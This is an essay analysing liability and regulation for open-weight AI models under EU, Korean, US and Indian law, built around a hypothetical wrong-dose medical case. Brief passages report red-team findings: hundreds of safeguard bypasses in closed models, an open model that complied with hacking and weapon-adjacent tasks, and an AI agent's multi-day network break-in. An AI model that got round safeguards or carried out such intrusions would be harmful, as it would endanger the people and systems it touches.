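EU law does almost the opposite. If a general-purpose model is below the threshold for systemic risk and has an open-source licence, its maker does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or downstream companies. A foreign maker also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. The maker must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data because, as the European Commission explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about either.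 The Act does not relax the rules for models with systemic risk, such as A's, even though their makers no longer have the control that some of their duties require.

The legislators assumed that openness already provides much of the transparency that documentation is for. To qualify, the maker has to publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. A deployer like D would therefore get some description of the limitations. But it might not learn where the training data came from or how the maker selected it, which ordinary documentation for downstream companies covers. The authorities would also lose their right to a record of how the maker tested the model. A maker can easily write all of this down before release.

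Suppliers to high-risk systems have a separate exemption if they publish their tool or component under an open-source licence. They do not have to make the written agreement with the system's provider that Article 25 otherwise requires. *Recital 89*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, only encourages them to publish documents such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model in a common format.

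This exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. B would therefore owe D an agreement if it published a medical chatbot that could still do many other things, but not if it published a small model that only recognises drug names. The 2026 amendment created slight doubt about whether the exemption covers the small model, because the amendment lists AI models separately from components, and the exemption mentions only components, tools, services and processes. But excluding general-purpose models would be unnecessary if no model could count as a component.

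### Testing two licences

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an open-source licence must let everyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the maker or to share modified versions on similar terms. It may contain safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to request a separate licence.

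The maker also loses the exemption if it charges for the model indirectly, such as by requiring users to buy support to get it or by offering it only on a website that shows them paid advertisements. Optional paid services are allowed. Using personal data counts as payment unless the data is used only for the model's security and brings no commercial gain.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 fails this test. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a handful of companies in the world are that large, but a limit based on the number of users is one of the Commission's own examples of a disqualifying term. For the largest version the licence makes no difference, because Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. For the version with 8 billion weights and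 about 15 trillion training tokens, it does:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta therefore has to document even this small model.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, but this service is optional because users can download R1 for free. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion weights active for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 should therefore qualify if DeepSeek has published enough information about its use, unless the Commission decides that it has systemic risk anyway. Both companies released these models before August 2025, so they have until August 2027 to comply.

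Because of a licence term unrelated to safety, Meta has to document a model with 8 billion weights, while DeepSeek is exempt from documenting a far larger one. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences from some Chinese makers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so those makers may soon lose the exemption in the same way.

### When a free model is a commercial product

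The product liability directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. It does not use the Commission's licence test, so the main question is whether the publisher was doing business.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a maker that supplies a model as part of its business places it on the market under the Act, even if it charges nothing. The directive treats products the same way. According to its preamble, posting software on an open repository is not in itself commercial, and non-profit organisations generally fall outside the directive. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The Blue Guide adds that authorities should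 consider how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions.

The table applies both laws to models without systemic risk. The first three publishers use an open-source licence.

| Publisher | Documentation duties under the AI Act | Liability under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who posts weights on an open repository | None | No |
| A university that publishes weights for research | None | Generally no |
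| A company that publishes weights and sells optional services | None | Probably |
| A company that charges its largest users | Yes | Yes |
| A company that offers the model only on its own website, with advertisements | Yes | Yes |

The third row matters most, because many companies that publish weights also sell access to their models. They could argue that they earn nothing from the weights themselves, but the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, treats software as commercial if the maker uses it as a platform for selling other services. If courts read the directive the same way, a company could be exempt from documenting a model and still be strictly liable for its defects. That would be a sensible result for injured people, although they would have less documentation to help prove a defect.

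When a company builds a volunteer's software into a commercial product, the directive makes the company liable for it, not the volunteer. Suppose C's merge alone caused the wrong dose. D would pay the patient €100,000 and could recover none of it under the directive, because the directive does not cover C and the models from A and B were not defective. If C had been a company that published the merge to attract customers, D could have recovered the money from C. The rule gives D a reason to test free models as carefully as paid ones and lets hobbyists publish without fear of claims under the directive.

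### American products built on Chinese weights

The House report gives an idea of how much business already depends on published weights. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen, released it on 20 November after an investigation that began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They examined three companies in detail, and Bot Mutiny summarises what they found:

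- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, by which it means at least $5,000 of computing costs. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could replace most others almost at once.
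- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer had identified the base model.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any of the Chinese makers or had paid them. If a fault in Qwen made Airbnb's assistant give guests dangerous advice, the guests could still sue Airbnb, but Airbnb would have no contract under which to claim its losses from Alibaba, and Alibaba would have no contractual duty to warn Airbnb.

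The chairmen want to reduce American dependence on China, and they chose three well-known companies that suited their point. Three examples cannot show how common the practice is, but the chairmen give a better indication of scale when they report that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository, although many people download models they never use.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including calls for American open models, a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. None of those would make a developer pay for harm. The chairmen blame the makers for the risk, but in practice they treat published weights as a problem for the companies that choose them.

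### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between closed and open models matters because a closed maker can withhold dangerous abilities only until someone publishes the weights of a model that also has them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, 29 days later, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

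AISI compared models' hacking abilities using short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Open models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | General | 177 days |
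| Mozilla, September 2026, citing Epoch AI | Average | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 from Z.ai | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering they use different tests. According to AISI, the gap in hacking had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it may be narrowing. All the estimates leave out unreleased models, so the best closed models may be further ahead than the table shows.

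If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill and its maker restricts access, a downloadable model with a similar skill might appear four to seven months later, going by AISI's range. Holding only closed makers responsible would therefore give defenders a few months. The same skill can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks the industry should still not publish dangerous capabilities, because criminal groups can change their tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can adapt.

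A free model that is three or four months behind closed models is good enough for many products, so D has little reason to pay for a closed model for the symptom checker, even though it could then contact the model's maker.

### What evidence would settle it

The exemptions do the most damage if makers that benefit from them take less care. So far there are only scattered examples of this. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks that could also serve to make weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2's maker, Z.ai, had also published no safety framework for it. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.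 Makers of closed models are not always careful either, since the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Refusals are a poor measure of a maker's care. A maker that publishes weights knows that users can remove the refusals, and might do more good by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Comparing an open Chinese model with a closed American one also doesn't isolate the effect of the exemption, because the makers differ in funding, national law and customers.

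A better study would compare makers whose open-weight licences qualify for the exemption with makers whose licences, like Meta's, don't. Neither group can recall a published model, so a difference in care would be easier to trace to the exemption. Researchers could give all the models the same medical and hacking tests and count how many of the faults the makers had disclosed. If the exempt makers had disclosed 20 faults out of 100 and the others 60, it would be hard to defend the exemption for companies. If the numbers were about equal, abolishing it would add paperwork and little safety. Makers choose their own licences, so the comparison would not be perfect. It is also too early to attempt it, because the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August.

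The fear that liability will discourage publication is easier to check. From 9 December 2026, the directive covers new commercial releases of weights but not releases by hobbyists. If companies then publish fewer models while hobbyists publish as many as before, liability is a likely reason. Legislators could then weigh the lost models against the injuries for which people receive compensation.

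## Whether a company abroad can be reached

The French patient gains nothing from A's share of responsibility, however fairly the law sets it, if nobody can make A pay. Suppose neither A, in China, nor B, in the United States, has an office in Europe. If D cannot pay, or pays and then tries to recover money from A and B, much depends on whether European law applies to them, whether somebody in Europe must take responsibility for them, and whether a court judgment against them could be collected.

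### The AI Act outside Europe

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the AI Act covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. The EU's 2026 amendment left both rules unchanged.

Without the rule on output, companies could easily avoid the law by having AI systems run abroad. The European Commission's *Recital 22* describes a European company that hires a contractor abroad for a high-risk task. The contractor's AI system processes the data and sends back only the result, so the system never enters the EU market. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which looks at organisations in four African countries, gives the example of a European lender that relies on a credit score calculated in Lagos.

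The article covers output used in the EU, while the recital mentions only output "intended to be used" there. If the Lagos company sells its score to a Nigerian bank, which later forwards it to Paris, the company might come under the Act on the article's wording because of a decision it knew nothing about. The recital's version is fairer, but a recital can only guide how a court reads an article.

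The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public repository, if it can be downloaded in the EU. The provider is the company that made the model, not the repository. A therefore had duties in the EU from the moment it posted its weights. B and C posted theirs the same way, but the rules for models don't apply to them because their changes were too small, not because they are abroad.

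### Makers that exclude the EU

A maker can also formally exclude its model from the EU, though the model may still end up there in another company's product. Suppose the maker supplies the model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the app is. The maker is then the model's provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' systems. If it has, the company that built the app becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

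If A's licence had excluded the EU, D might be the provider of a model trained with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. D would then have to notify the Commission, manage systemic risks and publish a summary of training data it had never seen. D would take on these duties without training anything, whereas under the one-third rule a fine-tuner takes on such duties only through a very large training run.

D could not realistically meet these duties, so the rule works more like a ban on using the model in Europe. The rule is defensible, because without it nobody would have these duties for a model that Europeans use every day. But D has to know about the exclusion, and C's download page may not mention A's terms for the original weights.

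Some makers already use such terms. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids use there. Meta does not license the versions of Llama 3.2 that can read images to people or companies based in the EU, but it exempts end users of products that contain the model. Tencent's wording probably meets the Commission's test, but Meta's probably does not, because it allows an American company to build the model into an app and sell the app in France.

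The guidelines don't specify whether a sentence in a licence is enough if anyone in Germany can still download the file. An exclusion could also help A in liability law. Under the European Union's product liability directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place its product on the EU market. A would have a good argument for this if it had forbidden all use in Europe, though the patient could still claim from D.

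### A representative for the authorities

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has written the required documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office can contact the representative instead of the provider about any compliance question. Non-EU providers of high-risk systems will also need a representative, under the European Commission's *Article 22*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that foreign providers of AI agents must also name a responsible person in the EU under the general rules on market surveillance.

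If A's representative has reason to think that A is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This warns the Commission but leaves it without a local contact just when it needs one. Fines for breaking the rules on models fall on the provider, not the representative. If A ignored a fine, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but A could ignore that order too.

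### Who pays in the manufacturer's place

The product liability directive helps injured people more, because it lets them claim compensation from certain parties in the EU when the manufacturer is outside it.

| Party in the EU | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Importer | The manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative | The same |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs, addresses or dispatches products for others | There is also no importer or representative in the EU |
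| Distributor | The injured person cannot identify a liable party in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |
| Online platform | The same, if the average consumer would also think that the platform or a trader under its control supplied the product |

The last two rows do not help the French patient. D is a manufacturer in the EU and its name is on the app, so the patient can identify a liable party even if D is bankrupt. The app store therefore does not have to pay. An importer or representative of A would be liable on the same conditions as A, whether or not D could pay.

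It is hard to say who imports downloaded weights. The European Union defines an importer as anyone who places a product from a third country on the EU market, that is, supplies it there commercially for the first time. If A's own upload was the first supply, A placed the model on the market itself and there is no importer. If A had excluded the EU, D might be the importer, since it would be the first to supply the weights there, through its app. But D is already liable as a manufacturer, so the patient would have no one new to sue. The best candidate for an importer is a European cloud company that copies a foreign model and sells access to it before anyone else has supplied it in the EU.

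The fulfilment category, which was written for warehouses, fits no better. A repository stores files and delivers them on request, which resembles two of the four services in the definition, but a court might well refuse to treat a web server as a warehouse. The AI Act has the same gap. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Act's importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. An importer of a finished high-risk system will have to check its paperwork, but nobody has to check the paperwork for model weights.

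Ordinary goods sold from abroad raise a similar problem. Dansk Erhverv, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, complained in *Online Marketplaces and products from sellers in 3rd countries* (2024) that product law still used decades-old definitions of terms such as "importer", although consumers now bought directly from foreign sellers through marketplaces. According to BEUC's *Who pays for the parcel* (2026), EU customs rules have treated the platform or its representative, rather than the consumer, as the importer of such parcels since 1 July 2026.

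Legislators could treat repositories as the importers of weights in the same way. But a marketplace earns money on each sale, while Hugging Face hosts millions of models that people download for free. If it were responsible for all of them, it would probably remove most models by small developers, whatever their quality.

That leaves A's authorised representative. The directive's definition covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer, and a representative under the AI Act seems to fit it. A small firm that agreed to store A's documents could therefore owe the patient €100,000 without having done anything wrong. It could claim the money from A, but would face the same difficulties as the patient. A careful firm would demand a deposit or insurance from A before signing.

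B has no representative, because the AI Act does not treat it as a provider. Most makers of smaller open-source models don't have one either, because they are exempt. Where such companies are involved, the patient may have nobody in the EU to claim from except D.

### Domestic representatives in South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The US International Trade Administration's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the thresholds. A company without a Korean office needs a representative if, in the previous year, it had total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of one million Korean users a day in the final three months of the year. A company that the ministry has fined for defying an order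 may also need one.

According to *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What does a domestic representative do?"), a column by a Korean lawyer (이, 2026), the representative submits safety reports, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the company's safety measures. If the representative breaks the law in doing so, the law attributes the breach to the foreign company. The EU directive, by contrast, makes the representative pay for harm caused by the foreign company's defective product. The ministry can contact the company through the Korean representative, but an injured person cannot collect compensation from that representative.

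The penalty for not appointing a domestic representative is small. The Act allows up to 30 million won, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), and the implementing decree sets a flat 20 million. For a company at the trillion-won threshold, that is 0.002% of revenue. The ministry is also deferring most fines for at least a year. The news article *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) reports that only Anthropic had registered a representative by early August, and that the ministry planned to meet the other foreign companies before the end of the year. Digital Today reports that OpenAI has named a representative under Korean privacy law and says it will also comply with the AI Basic Act.

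These figures come from a grace period, when companies faced no fine, so they don't show that the idea cannot work. Korean consumer law may provide a better test. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that large foreign platforms must name a representative for consumer disputes by 21 January, and that the Fair Trade Commission may investigate companies that don't.

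In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an agent there to accept court papers. An American patient would then not have to serve papers in China. The agent would not have to pay damages, and the court would still need power over A itself. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

### The same companies under Indian law

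India has no liability law for AI, so an injured user would rely on the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. It divides potential defendants into manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, suggest how the companies in an AI chain might fit:

- Companies that supply training data or develop models, such as A, are probably manufacturers.
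- Fine-tuners, such as B, may be sellers, and also service providers if they run the service themselves.
- Companies that use a fine-tuned model to offer a service, such as D, are service providers.

Merging is more like fine-tuning than training a model from scratch, so C would probably be a seller too. "Seller" is an odd label for B, which created the medical version and gave it away, but the label doesn't necessarily protect B from liability. Under the Act, a seller that altered a product is liable if the alteration was a substantial factor in the harm.

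The Act also makes a seller liable in the manufacturer's place if nobody can serve court papers on the manufacturer or enforce an order against it. This would work well if B were an Indian company. But B is American, so an Indian patient who couldn't reach the manufacturer would have to sue another foreign company instead.

D might also escape. The Act does not cover free services, so Kumar and colleagues warn that it may exclude harm from free AI apps. They know of no consumer case about AI in the Indian courts so far, and Indian judges may classify the companies differently.

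### Which court can hear the case

The directive does not determine which court hears a claim, which country's law applies or how to enforce a judgment. Other laws do.

Under the EU's Brussels I Regulation, the patient can sue D in Germany, where D has its seat, or in France, where the injury happened. For defendants outside the EU, the regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction to national rules. French courts accept injury claims if the damage occurred in France, so the patient can sue A and B there too. French law also lets French citizens sue foreigners in France on the basis of the claimant's nationality, but foreign courts may refuse to enforce a judgment that rests on that basis alone.

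The court must then notify the defendants. China accepts foreign court papers only through a central authority, and this process can take many months. B is easier to notify because the United States also allows other methods.

The patient could instead sue B in its home state, where the court certainly has power over it. B might reply that France is a more convenient place for the trial, and American judges often accept that argument when the claimant lives abroad. In return, they usually require the defendant to submit to the foreign court. That would help the patient, because B could no longer argue that the French court had no power over it.

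An American patient would find it harder to sue A. A state's courts can hear a claim against a foreign company only if the company deliberately did business in that state and the claim is connected to that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's machine injured a worker's hand in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that the worker could not sue the company there. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor but had not targeted New Jersey.

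A has a similar defence if all it did was post weights for the whole world. The defence would be weaker if A also sold API access to customers in the patient's state. The AI LEAD Act could help the patient, because in some federal claims a court may consider a foreign company's contacts with the whole country.

### Which country's law applies

In a French court, the EU's Rome II Regulation determines the applicable law. Article 5, on product liability, provides a list of countries to try in order:

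1. the country where the injured person lives
2. the country where that person acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred.

Each country on the list counts only if somebody marketed the product there. If the defendant could not reasonably foresee that the product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in that country, the law of the defendant's own country applies instead. A court can also depart from the list if the case is clearly more closely connected with another country.

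French law applies to D because the patient lives in France and D marketed the symptom checker there. For A and B, the court must first decide whether "the product" means the app or the weights. Either way, a company that lets anyone in the world download its model should expect someone to use it in France, so French law should apply to A and B too. That includes the directive's presumptions once France has adopted them.

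The exception could protect A if A had excluded the EU in its licence and blocked European downloads. The patient would then have to prove the case under Chinese law, where it is unsettled whether free weights count as a product. Even with those limits, A might have foreseen that people would ignore the licence. B could rely on the exception only if it had set limits of its own, because A's licence does not show what B expected.

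### Whether a judgment is worth anything abroad

Suppose the French court orders A, B and D to pay €100,000, jointly and severally. Any other EU country, including Germany, will enforce the judgment against D without a new trial. If A or B has money in the EU, such as payments due from European customers, the patient may be able to seize it. Otherwise, the patient needs a Chinese or American court to enforce the judgment.

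China enforces a foreign judgment if it has a treaty with the country that issued it or if that country would enforce a Chinese judgment. The French patient could rely on a treaty that France and China signed in 1987. A Chinese court could still refuse if A had not received proper notice or if the French court lacked jurisdiction by Chinese standards. Chinese law also allows injury claims where the harm occurred, which should help the patient show that the French court had jurisdiction. Germany has no such treaty with China. If D paid the patient and won a recourse judgment against A in Germany, D would have to convince a Chinese court that Germany enforces Chinese judgments.

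State law governs the enforcement of foreign judgments in the United States. Most states enforce foreign money judgments if the procedure was fair and the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant by American standards. B would argue that the French court lacked jurisdiction because B published its weights for everyone, never did business in France and had no part in D's decision to sell there. An American judge might accept this argument even though the French court had rejected it.

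No global treaty solves this. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention binds the EU, but the United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not joined. Even if both countries joined, the convention might not help the patient. In cases of physical injury, it covers a judgment from the place of injury only if the act that directly caused the harm also happened there, and A and B trained their models at home. A judgment can also qualify on other grounds, such as the defendant's consent, but A and B are unlikely to consent.

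Pursuing A may also cost the patient more than it is likely to bring in. If translations, Chinese lawyers and fees come to €40,000, and the chance of collecting €100,000 from A is 30%, the expected recovery is only €30,000, so the claim is not worth pursuing. If 100 patients with the same injury sued together at a total cost of €200,000, the expected recovery would be €3 million. The directive allows someone to claim on behalf of several injured people, which may be the only realistic way to pursue A.

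### A local party in every market

These difficulties are the best argument for making every foreign maker appoint a representative in each market who must pay if the maker does not. The patient could sue a local company in a familiar court and enforce the judgment without going to a foreign court. The representative would have the contract with the maker and could insist on a deposit. Foreign companies would also lose an unfair advantage over local ones, which already have to answer for their products. EURATEX (2025), the European textile industry's association, joined a call for this kind of rule for goods from outside the EU and described an obligation to appoint a legally responsible person in the EU as "long overdue".

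However, a representative can pay damages only from the money it has, and a German limited company needs just €25,000 of capital. If A appointed a company with only that much and 50 patients each won €100,000, they would receive €500 each. Requiring insurance would solve this for ordinary injuries, but insurers offer little cover for AI risks, and premiums would be highest for the makers that are hardest to assess.

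Foreign makers might also withdraw. Suppose a representative with proper insurance costs €100,000 a year in each country, and a maker earns a profit of 20% on sales. The maker then needs €500,000 of annual sales in a country to cover that cost. It would stay in Germany but might leave Malta, unless a single representative could serve the whole EU, as the AI Act allows. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) told the South Korean government that unpredictable liability for other companies' changes would discourage developers from distributing general-purpose AI at all.

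Withdrawal is a bigger problem with published weights. Europeans lose the product when a company closes its API to them. If a maker's licence excludes Europe instead, they can still download the weights, and people like C may go on sharing modified copies, but Europeans would lose the maker as a defendant.

Local parties would also face new burdens. Reed Smith warns that importers, distributors and representatives now face a greater risk of strict liability claims, and advises them to improve their contracts, records and insurance. Suppose a shop in Belgium imports 500 talking toys a year with a language model inside and makes €10 on each. One injury that costs the shop €100,000 would take 20 years of that profit. The shop could not have tested the model, but unlike the injured child, it could have asked the manufacturer for proof of insurance or imported a different toy.

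The requirement makes most sense for companies that earn money in a market, since they can afford a representative and have a reason to stay. Korea's thresholds follow this logic, but its fines are too low to matter and its representatives do not pay victims. Combining the Korean thresholds, the EU's liability for representatives and compulsory insurance would be better than either system alone. But it would not cover a maker like A if A only posts its weights and earns nothing in Europe. In that case, the company that puts the model into a product in Europe will usually be the only one within reach.

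## Whether harm can be traced and who could have prevented it

A court has to know whose work caused the wrong dose in order to divide the French patient's €100,000 fairly among A, B, C and D. A legislator trying to prevent the next wrong dose needs to know which company could have stopped it at the lowest cost, and that may be a different company. For example, B's medical examples may have caused the fault, while D could have caught it with a filter that takes an afternoon to write.

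### Faults without a single source

Nobody can take B's contribution out of the model and test it separately, because B's training adjusted weights that A had already set. A fault can also need two causes. Suppose A's model mixes up two drugs with similar names because of how A trained it, but it declines to recommend doses, so the error never shows. B then uses examples to train it to recommend doses, and a patient is harmed. Removing either A's error or B's training would have kept the patient safe. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test both companies caused the harm, but it doesn't settle how to divide the loss. Merging two models that each give the right dose can also produce a model that doesn't.

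### The accountability horizon

Each company in the chain can usually see only the companies directly before and after it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon" (*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, 2023). For example, a deployer can see the download page of the fine-tuner that supplied its model, but not the documents the base model was trained on, and the base model maker may not know that the deployer exists. Cen and colleagues consider mapping the links between organisations a necessary step towards accountability.

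The horizon also applies to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user asks anything. Several companies in a chain can each add their own, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only what it wrote. Suppose D rents a model instead of downloading one. The maker tells the model to keep answers short, the cloud platform tells it not to alarm people, and D tells it always to name a dose. Together, these instructions might lead the model to leave out the warning about children, even though no company asked for that, and D could read only its own instruction.

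In the symptom checker example, D decided to give medical advice with a model whose history it could not see. D can be held accountable for that decision even if it cannot explain the fault. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, published in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, concludes that often no single organisation can legitimately be held accountable, which seems too strong for this case.

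### Asking every version the same questions

The most direct way to locate a fault is to ask every version of the model the same questions. An expert could test A's model, B's fine-tune, the other fine-tune, C's merge and D's finished app. If the first three each get 10 doses in 1,000 wrong and the merge gets 40 wrong, merging probably introduced the fault.

Smaller differences between versions take more questions to detect. The expert needs about 2,300 questions per version, or 11,500 answers for all five, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level. That is too much work for one patient's claim, but not for the claims of 500 patients.

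Published weights have an advantage here because anyone who kept the files can repeat the test years later. A maker that sells access may have replaced the model since the accident, and only that maker can run the old version.

The comparison shows when the fault appeared, but not why. In the case of the two similar drug names, it would implicate only B, because A's model never output a dose. The expert would have to repeat B's training on a different base model and check whether the wrong doses disappeared to identify A's part, which would take another 10^23 FLOP. Repeating C's merge takes almost no compute, so merging is the easiest step in the chain to investigate by experiment.

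### When merges fail

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested many such merges in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected 12 public fine-tunes of each. As in C's situation, nobody had designed these fine-tunes to work together. For each base model, the researchers merged 15 random groups each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes, and then all 12. They used six merging methods and tested the results on 16 standard question sets, at least two of them medical.

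The table shows how often the merged model scored higher than its base model, averaged over the four base models. The last column gives the average change in accuracy when all 12 fine-tunes were merged.

| Method | Merges of 2 | Merges of 4 | Merges of 12 | Change with 12 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 49% | 88% | 100% | +1.02 |
| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23% | 58% | 100% | +1.07 |
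| Model Stock | 53% | 77% | 100% | +0.13 |
| TIES | 78% | 85% | 75% | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | 22% | 0% | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33% | 30% | 0% | −5.36 |

Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, adds up the changes that each fine-tuner made to the base model. With two fine-tunes, it beat the base model only about half the time, but with six or more it always did. Two of the newer methods performed worse as more models were merged. Merging all 12 with Iso-C lowered the larger Llama model's score by almost 9 points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods did, which Hitit and colleagues think explains the losses.

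The study's most useful feature for a court is that it tested every merging method on the same groups of fine-tunes. Differences between the rows therefore come from the method, which the person merging chooses. An expert could merge the two models C combined again, using another method. If the new model no longer gave wrong doses, C's choice of method would be a likely cause.

A low score alone would not prove much against C, because only 25% of the individual fine-tunes beat their own base model, and a poor merge may have inherited their weaknesses. The study also measured average accuracy, not dangerous faults, so a merged model could gain a point overall and still start confusing adult and child doses.

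### Fingerprints and records

Comparing versions requires knowing which models went into the product. If the companies won't say, an investigator can look for a fingerprint, which is a pattern in a model's weights or answers that remains after later training.

Such tests work well when the weights are available. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and their test correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, needs only the models' answers. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, it found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct.

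Marks that a maker adds on purpose can be more fragile. Cong, Ran and colleagues found in *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) that the watermark they tested did not survive merging, though the fingerprint did.

These tests can show that D's model was derived from A's, which helps if A denies it, but not that A's training caused the wrong dose.

A bill of materials is a written record that lists a product's components, such as the base model and its version, the data sets and the licences. D can use a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, to confirm that its copy is identical to the one C posted. But changing a single weight changes the code completely, so comparing checksums won't show that two models are closely related.

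A lineage record adds the order of events. For AI agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) defines it as an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handover between agents. Logs can be very detailed. Hilbert describes a four-and-a-half-day break-in by an AI agent, from which investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions. But a log of an agent's actions doesn't identify the training that caused them.

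Bills of materials and lineage records also depend on companies to report accurately, and some companies leave things out, as Cursor's maker did with its Chinese base model. These records are most useful when the companies writing them expect someone to check them.

### What 1,901 incidents reveal

Most people who try to trace a harm start with news reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, mainly to see whether companies had warned investors about such risks. They could check this for the 1,901 incidents that involved a company with suitable filings at the US securities regulator, but first they had to work out who was involved in each incident.

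Two language models coded each incident, applying the AI Act's definitions of deployer and provider to the use that led to the harm. An upstream provider was whoever had supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. The models labelled each party as named, described without a name, or unknown, and had to support each label with a quotation from the incident's record or a linked article.

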